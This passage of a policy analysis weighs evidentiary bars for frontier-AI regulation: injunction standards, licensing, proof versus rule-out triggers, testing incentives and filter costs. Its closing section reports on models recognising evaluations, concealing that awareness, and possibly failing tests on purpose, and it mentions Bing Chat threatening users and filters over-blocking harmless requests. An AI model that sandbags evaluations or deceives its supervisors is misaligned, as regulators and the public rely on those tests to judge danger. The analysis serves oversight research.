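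Cimino compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The comparison is accurate about who decides, since officials go to court under both section 13 of the workplace law and section 7 of the chemicals law. On other points, Anthropic's draft is stricter than those laws. The workplace law does not require the judge to consider the employer's losses, and since 2016 the chemicals law has required courts to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical is imminently hazardous.

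Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails for a different reason. A government can weigh ordinary workplace and chemical dangers against benefits, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent. Mowshowitz notes that even under section 13, a court can stop the dangerous work before the employer has had a chance to respond. The government would know little about a model beyond what an evaluator chosen by its developer had reported, so it is odd to require a separate case.

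The June order is the best argument for Anthropic's approach. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. An official who can halt a product worth billions can also threaten to halt it for reasons unrelated to safety. A judge who examines the evidence afresh is much better protection against this than a lenient court, which might approve any order backed by a plausible record.

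But the draft would not provide that protection against another order like the one in June. Cimino wrote that the new procedure would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. An administration with weak evidence could therefore avoid the judge and the high bar by using export controls again.

Congress could combine the two designs. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting perhaps 14 days, which only a court that examined the evidence for itself could extend. This would let the government stop a release in an emergency without leaving a company blocked for months on one official's judgment.

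Cimino defended the thresholds in Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion, on the grounds that California law uses the same ones. California uses them mainly to decide which risks a company must discuss and which incidents it must report, so if they are too high, the public loses some information. In Anthropic's draft, the same thresholds would determine whether the government could stop the model at all. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

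The draft also left out some ideas from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for controlling the speed of AI development. Cimino said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. An emergency power against imminent danger is poorly suited to pacing, which is meant to begin before any single model is an emergency.

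### When a statute leaves the test to judges

If Congress sends the regulator to court without specifying a test, judges will probably apply the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar during training off southern California because the noise can injure whales. A lower court had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the groups had a strong case. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and required them to show that irreparable harm was "likely".

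A party seeking an injunction must also show that it will probably win the case, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The Navy won mainly because the Court thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed the possible harm to whales. The balance of hardships includes the hardship on both sides, unlike the list in Anthropic's draft.

*Winter* is a poor fit for rare catastrophes because it requires harm to be "likely." A 2 percent chance that a model will cause a million deaths is far more serious than a 90 percent chance that sonar will injure a few whales, but only the sonar meets that requirement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that courts had often accepted a lower probability of harm when the rest of the case was very strong. An AI law would also need to let courts accept a lower probability when the harm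 would be very large.

Congress has to say so clearly if it wants courts to grant injunctions under an easier test than usual. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a federal labour agency sought an injunction making Starbucks reinstate workers it had dismissed during a union campaign. The lower courts applied an easier "reasonable cause" test, which the Supreme Court rejected because Congress had not clearly displaced the usual four-part test. A bill that merely let the Commerce Department "seek an injunction" against a dangerous model could therefore require proof that a catastrophe was likely, even if its sponsors wanted a much lower standard.

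### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would create a licensing system in which an advanced model needs approval before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. They say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does.

A licensing law that requires prior approval normally keeps a model off the market until officials decide, unless the law sets a deadline, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays on sale if the Commerce Department never files a petition. Since 2016, the rule for new chemicals has also kept products off the market until officials decide. Like licensing, it delays harmless products.

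A licensing law that makes developers prove safety still needs a standard of proof, because moving the burden to the developer does not by itself determine how cautious the system will be. A developer that must show its model is "more likely than not" safe could get approval for a model with a 45 percent chance of being dangerous. If the developer had to rule out danger, it might never get approval for any frontier model.

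The SAFE AI Act would combine routine testing with an emergency power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November. Jacobs described the emergency power as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should be able to show they have done their homework before a wide release.

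The two statements point to different burdens of proof. An emergency power usually requires the government to show danger, while Maloy's remark implies that developers should show care. Both can be right, because the first concerns an extraordinary order and the second routine approval. If Jacobs's phrase became the legal test, it could set a high bar, since "immediate" leaves less room for delayed harm than "present or impending".

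Hashim and colleagues consider the later discussion draft the strongest of the three bills in Congress. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, could also limit how quickly a developer's models gained new capabilities. That limit comes closest to what Amodei's essay proposed, and imposing it would not require showing that a particular model is about to cause a disaster.

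### A model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next week, and the best estimate of the chance that it can help amateurs make a pathogen is 10 percent. If it can, releasing it brings a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000, and the expected harm is $500 million.

With the invented costs used earlier, a permanent block would do $1.5 billion more harm than good. A three-month block costs only $200 million if the model is harmless. If tests during those months would show whether it is, the delay has an expected net gain of $120 million, slightly more than the $100 million gain from releasing the model with added safeguards. A good law would therefore allow the three-month block but not the permanent one.

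| Procedure | What it requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A national security or foreign policy reason | Officials can block the model at once |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A short block is probably lawful |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk, in the judge's own view | Probably no block |
| Ordinary injunction (*Winter*) | Irreparable harm is "likely" | No block |
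| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on how sure the approver must be |
| SAFE AI Act emergency order | "serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words | Doubtful |

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could argue that a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a large disaster is material, and that the risk is impending because the release is a week away. The developer would reply that the Secretary must prove the model has the dangerous capability before predicting any harm from it, because the capability is a matter of present fact. English judges take that view in child protection cases. The Secretary has the better argument, because the bill requires a finding that the model presents a *risk*, and an unresolved 10 percent chance that the model has a deadly capability is a risk.

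If the tests were inconclusive, the Secretary could renew the order every 90 days on much the same evidence. The short block could then become permanent, which would not be justified on these numbers. Congress could prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at each renewal. The same model might also pass its evaluation under the bill, since benefits of $2 billion outweigh an expected harm of $500 million.

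Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is foreseeable and imminent. The judge might accept this, because foreseeable harms need not be probable, but would then have to consider the $200 million cost of the delay. Many judges would probably reject the delay. The department would have a much better case if there were a 90 percent chance that the capability is real. The draft could therefore work well against a danger that evaluators have already demonstrated, but much less well against one they need time to investigate.

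In a licensing system, the developer of a model that is 90 percent likely to be harmless would easily get approval if it had to show only that the model was more likely than not to be safe. If the approver had to be 95 percent sure, the developer would need to do more tests first. The three-month block is meant to give time for those tests, and the developer would have a strong reason to finish them quickly.

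Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency power would be available almost immediately. During that time, the government would have to show a serious and immediate danger without the evaluators who could best judge whether there was one. A lower threshold for short emergency orders would make more sense then. Congress could raise it once the evaluators had started work, since they might determine whether a model was dangerous before its release, without any block.

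## What low and high bars do to developers and regulators

The bills before Congress would let the government act on very different amounts of evidence, and the state laws and company frameworks differ just as much. People debating these texts often call the probability word and the standard of proof together a low or high bar. A duty with a low bar applies on weak evidence of a modest danger, while one with a high bar applies only on strong evidence of a probable danger. The choice of bar also affects what companies try to find out about their own models, and so what evidence a regulator will have later.

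### The case for acting early

Supporters of a low bar argue that if a government waits for proof of a catastrophic risk, the proof may come only when the catastrophe happens. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma alone doesn't favour either a low or a high bar.

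*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. One reason is that companies choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Another reason is that a dangerous system can work well for a long time. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the method used earlier for clean test runs, nine successes support only the claim that the chance of disaster is below about 28 percent per flight.

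Casper and colleagues also compare a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco with a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. The doctor and the members of Congress both asked for better evidence before the government acted. The resemblance proves little, because people who wanted more evidence were wrong about tobacco but right about saccharin.

Some supporters of a low bar would keep a model off the market until its developer had made a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this model will not help an amateur make a pathogen", and breaks it into smaller claims that somebody can check. It might argue that the model lacks the knowledge, or that filters would catch the dangerous requests. It makes sense to ask the developer for this argument because it knows the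 model best. Unlike a list of test scores, a safety case also shows a regulator which steps depend on weak evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same structure. Anthropic concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe harmful tendencies that show up everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Of its four supporting arguments, two reach only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose each argument cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Starting from even odds, four independent arguments would reduce the probability to about 1 percent. But if all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, they might be worth no more than one argument, and the probability would be 25 percent. A regulator needs skilled staff to work out how the arguments are connected.

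### The case for waiting

Supporters of a high bar doubt that anyone can estimate these probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider such estimates meaningless for the most advanced AI because there is no past data to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds compared with ordinary computer systems.

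They are right that the estimates are poor, but a legislature that declines to estimate must still decide whether to require safeguards. In the earlier table of three duties, safeguards costing $100 million would prevent $2 billion of harm if the danger is real. A legislature that doesn't require them is acting as if the chance of danger were below 5 percent.

A stronger objection is that precaution can itself cause harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including regulation, if applied consistently. A government that delays a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. In his view, the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

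In June 2026, for example, an order was issued against two of Anthropic's models. According to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, about 100 security leaders wrote a letter demanding its reversal, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company's model filled the gap. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. Blocking such a model could therefore raise or lower the risk of cyberattacks. The letter is testimony from people who wanted the model back, and it would be very hard to count the attacks they would otherwise have stopped.

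Sunstein's objection defeats a rule based only on a model's dangers. It is much weaker against a low bar set by weighing both kinds of mistake, as the threshold formula does. Sunstein also defended a narrower principle for catastrophes: governments should sometimes guard against the worst outcome even when they can't assign probabilities to it, provided that they consider the cost. The AI bills cover harms starting at around 50 deaths or $1 billion, which include some catastrophes of that kind and many far smaller disasters.

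Supporters of a high bar also fear that officials will abuse a power to act on mere suspicion. This is a strong reason to require good evidence before officials can block a model, but a weak reason to require it before they can ask for a report, because abusing the power to ask for reports can do much less damage.

### A different bar for each duty

The third position is that the bar should rise with the burden of the duty, and people on both sides already accept much of it. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues count among the supporters of "evidence-based" policy, ask for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for a lower standard when it isn't. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They concede that thin evidence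 can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to register a model or report on its risks, because the rule will produce better evidence.

Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were all in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. The remaining dispute is mostly about the middle of the range, such as mandatory safeguards or a three-month delay, and about how burdensome these duties are.

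The best data on expert opinion come from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford, GovAI and the OECD. In autumn 2024, they asked 379 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The table gives the average ratings for some of the duties.

| If a model exceeds | The company should | Average |
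|---|---|---|
| A risk threshold | Examine the model further before release | 1.49 |
| A risk threshold | Not release the model, as a strict rule | 0.00 |
| A capability threshold | Add safeguards | 1.23 |
| A capability threshold | Notify an independent public body | 1.16 |
| A capability threshold | Prepare a safety case | 0.97 |
| A capability threshold | Pause if it cannot add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |

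The first two rows fit a graded approach well. With the same trigger, the experts strongly supported the light duty and were evenly balanced on the heavy one, mainly because they considered methods of estimating risk unreliable. But support did not fall steadily as the burden rose, since adding safeguards scored slightly higher than notifying a public body. The experts also agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty (1.38), although the survey had no question about which side should lose when the evidence is unclear.

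Companies may resist even the light duties. Participants from the private sector rated notifying a public body 0.5 on average, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. The averages for using computing power to pick out models for closer scrutiny were −0.17 and 0.79, respectively. Only about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector, so these gaps are rough estimates. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked participants directly whether thresholds are an appropriate tool.

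A common objection to graded duties is that the light ones lead to heavier ones. A company that reports a worrying test result gives officials a reason to demand safeguards, and perhaps gives victims a reason to sue. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but answer that officials who go further after reading a report do so because of the evidence in it, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. That is convincing as long as the heavier duty has its own, higher bar. If officials can treat a report as sufficient grounds for a block, companies have good reason to fear reporting.

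The bigger practical weakness of a graded system is that it assumes there will be time to move from a report to a test and then to a safeguard. The EPA had a very low threshold for ordering tests on chemicals but still ordered few, because each order took years. AI models improve much faster, so a regulator could still be at the testing stage when a dangerous model comes out.

### Whether it pays to test

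A trigger makes a company better or worse off for learning about its own model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model can help amateurs make a pathogen. A test that would settle the question costs $2 million, and the safeguards the law requires for a model with that capability cost $100 million. If the developer tests, it pays $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of owing another $100 million, so its expected cost is $22 million. How much it saves by not testing depends on the trigger.

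| | Duty applies once someone proves the capability | Duty applies until someone rules the capability out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not test | $0 | $100 million |
| Developer tests | $22 million | $22 million |

Under a trigger based on proof, a developer thus saves $22 million by not running the test, unless an outsider is likely to run it. Under the rule-out trigger, not running the test costs the developer $78 million more than running it. A trigger that depends on what the developer *knows* has the same effect as one based on proof.

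A company has other reasons to test, such as what a disaster would cost it. With these numbers, testing pays for itself under the proof trigger if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost the company more than $110 million on average, since a 20 percent chance of losing $110 million is an expected loss of $22 million. Strong liability law can therefore restore some of the incentive to test that a proof trigger removes. It works less well against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

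The evidence that companies avoid such knowledge is indirect. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide's warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help the other side in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as an example of internal documents about a risk hurting a company at trial. This evidence shows that lawyers see the incentive and advise clients to respond to it, but not how many tests companies have skipped.

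Some evidence also weighs against the claim that proof triggers discourage testing. The leading AI companies run many dangerous-capability tests that no statute requires, and Bengio and colleagues report that several of them released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These companies had promised to test, and their reputations were at stake. A smaller developer that has made no such promise might behave more like the developer in the table. There appears to be no study comparing how much companies test under different trigger wordings, so the claim rests mainly on argument, though the argument is a good one.

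A legislature can weaken the incentive by making the test itself compulsory. Casper and colleagues recommend several measures that do this, including risk assessments by the developer and by an independent third party. The independent assessment matters because the developer can still choose a weak test. In the survey, experts favoured having accredited third parties verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.28) more than having companies do so themselves (0.79).

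### When every model meets the trigger

The rule-out trigger rewards testing only while a test might clear the model. In the example, the $2 million test is worth running if it has more than a 2 percent chance of sparing the developer the $100 million safeguards. Once models are so capable that no affordable test can clear them, a company that cares only about this duty saves money by skipping the test and adding the safeguards. This protects the public, but nobody learns how dangerous the model is.

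In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help amateurs make a biological weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model can give such help. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the next threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts. A strict rule-out trigger at that threshold could have imposed new duties because of that uncertainty.

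If every frontier model meets a trigger, a simpler rule that named all frontier models would have the same coverage and avoid disputes over whether each model qualifies. Such a broad trigger does no harm when the duty is easy to meet, but it becomes a problem when a regulator uses it to decide which models to examine. Suppose ten models all meet a "cannot rule out" test and the regulator has enough staff to examine two. The regulator can't use that test to choose between them, whereas "more likely than not" might have picked out the worst two. The regulator then needs a second, stricter measure, or a ranking of the models by their test results.

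### Vague words and who reads them

Evaluators often report findings in words that fit several triggers. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research. This finding would probably meet a trigger for models that "may" have the ability, but clearly fail one for models that "have been shown" to have it. It might or might not meet a trigger for models that present a "material risk", because METR gave no percentage. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. That is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it also gives the company a chance to influence wording that its duties could depend on.

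Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capability thresholds in frontier AI frameworks mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and often leave out outside conditions that affect how likely it is. A threshold defined this way leaves the company to judge the likelihood itself.

Companies also increasingly measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose every company may release a model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by up to 10 percent over the best model already on sale. Eight successive releases that each raised it by the full 10 percent would more than double the chance (1.1<sup>8</sup> is about 2.1). A trigger that uses the word "additional"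 should therefore name a fixed baseline, such as the world before a certain date.

In the Schuett survey, experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). These figures measure experts' concerns rather than companies' conduct, which was mixed in the cases described in earlier sections. OpenAI read the trigger for its misalignment safeguards narrowly when it had a model to release, but later rated another model Critical on evidence it could have disputed. Anthropic also chose a less favourable reading of vague words in 2026, when it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

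Vague wording burdens careful companies more than careless ones. If a law covers models with a "significant" chance of causing harm, a cautious developer may comply when it estimates a 2 percent chance, while a bold competitor waits for 40 percent. Officials can also use the vagueness against a company they dislike. Supporters of a low bar and supporters of a high bar therefore both have reason to want the law to state a number, though they would choose different ones.

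### What precautionary safeguards cost

Precaution mostly affects harmless users, even when the safeguards work well. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, and 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. It stops 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99 percent of its blocks are mistakes. The filter could still be justified if a mistaken block wastes five minutes and a missed question might help somebody start an epidemic.

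Real figures are scarce. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology filters on Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while virology, toxicology and other work with both peaceful and harmful uses remained barred. *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (IT之家, 2026) attributes the figure to Anthropic's own tests and adds that requests about professional biology research and drug development also remained restricted.

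If the new filters catch dangerous questions as well as the old ones did, then most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. With the invented numbers above, an 85 percent cut in false alarms would mean about 8,500 fewer harmless questions blocked a day. But the same drop could have happened because Anthropic decided to let more dangerous questions through. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without a figure for dangerous questions missed. They also can't calculate the total harm from the blocks without knowing how many there were originally.

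The remaining restrictions fall on a small group. A virologist may lose the use of the best available model for their entire field, whereas a student who cannot get an answer about viruses can open a textbook. Averages across all users hide this difference, so a regulator that wants to know how much a safeguard burdens users should ask how often it mistakenly blocks professionals.

In cybersecurity, the public evidence is mainly complaints. Security researchers objected in June that Fable 5's filters blocked simple, harmless tasks such as analysing code, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Anthropic partly conceded the point when it released Fable 5.1 in September, saying its filters would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses". It had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. It expected fewer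 false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more blocks than with Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic reduces these drawbacks by offering vetted people and organisations the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1. This lets a company keep a low bar for the general public without blocking every professional. It works badly for independent researchers or small hospitals that cannot easily pass the vetting. It also lets the company decide who counts as legitimate.

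None of these figures supports a conclusion about release bans, because a ban withholds the whole model, while a filter that mistakenly blocks a question leaves the rest available. The measured drawbacks of filters are a reason to make filters more accurate, but they are little evidence of whether the trigger for applying them is too low.

### Models that recognise tests

Every trigger that depends on evaluations also depends on the model behaving in tests roughly as it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become a less safe assumption, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

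Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The model may have considered this without believing it, and even believing it would not mean that the model acted differently. The figure does show that evaluators can no longer assume the model is unaware of them.

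Models also seldom disclose that they have recognized an evaluation. In tests by the same institute, described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. An evaluator who counted only written disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognized evaluations less often.

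Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped the model's choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's wording leaves the meaning of the figure unclear, and the company offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. There is therefore good data showing that models notice tests, but the claim that this hides serious danger in today's models still rests mostly on argument.

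It matters a great deal for rule-out wording, because a clean result might mean only that the model noticed the test. In an earlier example, 60 failures in a row reduced a regulator's estimate that a model had a dangerous capability from 30 percent to about 2 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a capable model would recognise the test and deliberately fail every time, the same 60 failures reduce the estimate only to about 6 percent. Even a million failures would leave it at about 4 percent, because a model that always hides its ability would produce them too.

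If the chance of deliberate failure were 20 percent, the probability could never fall below about 8 percent. However much the developer spent on repeating the test, it could not bring the probability below the 5 percent threshold for safeguards in the earlier table. A rule-out trigger would cover every model for which the regulator had that doubt.

Under proof-of-danger wording, by contrast, if a model hides a capability, the proof never arrives and the duty never applies. When a model does show a capability, the proof is as good as before, because a model that breaks into a well-defended network can do so whether or not it knows that the network is simulated. Harmful *tendencies* are harder to prove. If a model deceives its supervisors in a test, its developer can argue that it recognised an artificial situation and was playing along. California's SB 53 partly allows for this argument, since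 it does not require developers to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings, to detect awareness that a model does not express. It warns that without such access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. This access could lower the 10 percent in the example, which more runs of the same test cannot do. A developer that refuses it should not get full credit for a clean result.

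Evidence from ordinary use also becomes more valuable as tests become less reliable. If a model deceives its developer during real work, the developer will find it much harder to blame the behavior on an artificial test. This strengthens the case for requiring developers to report ambiguous incidents.
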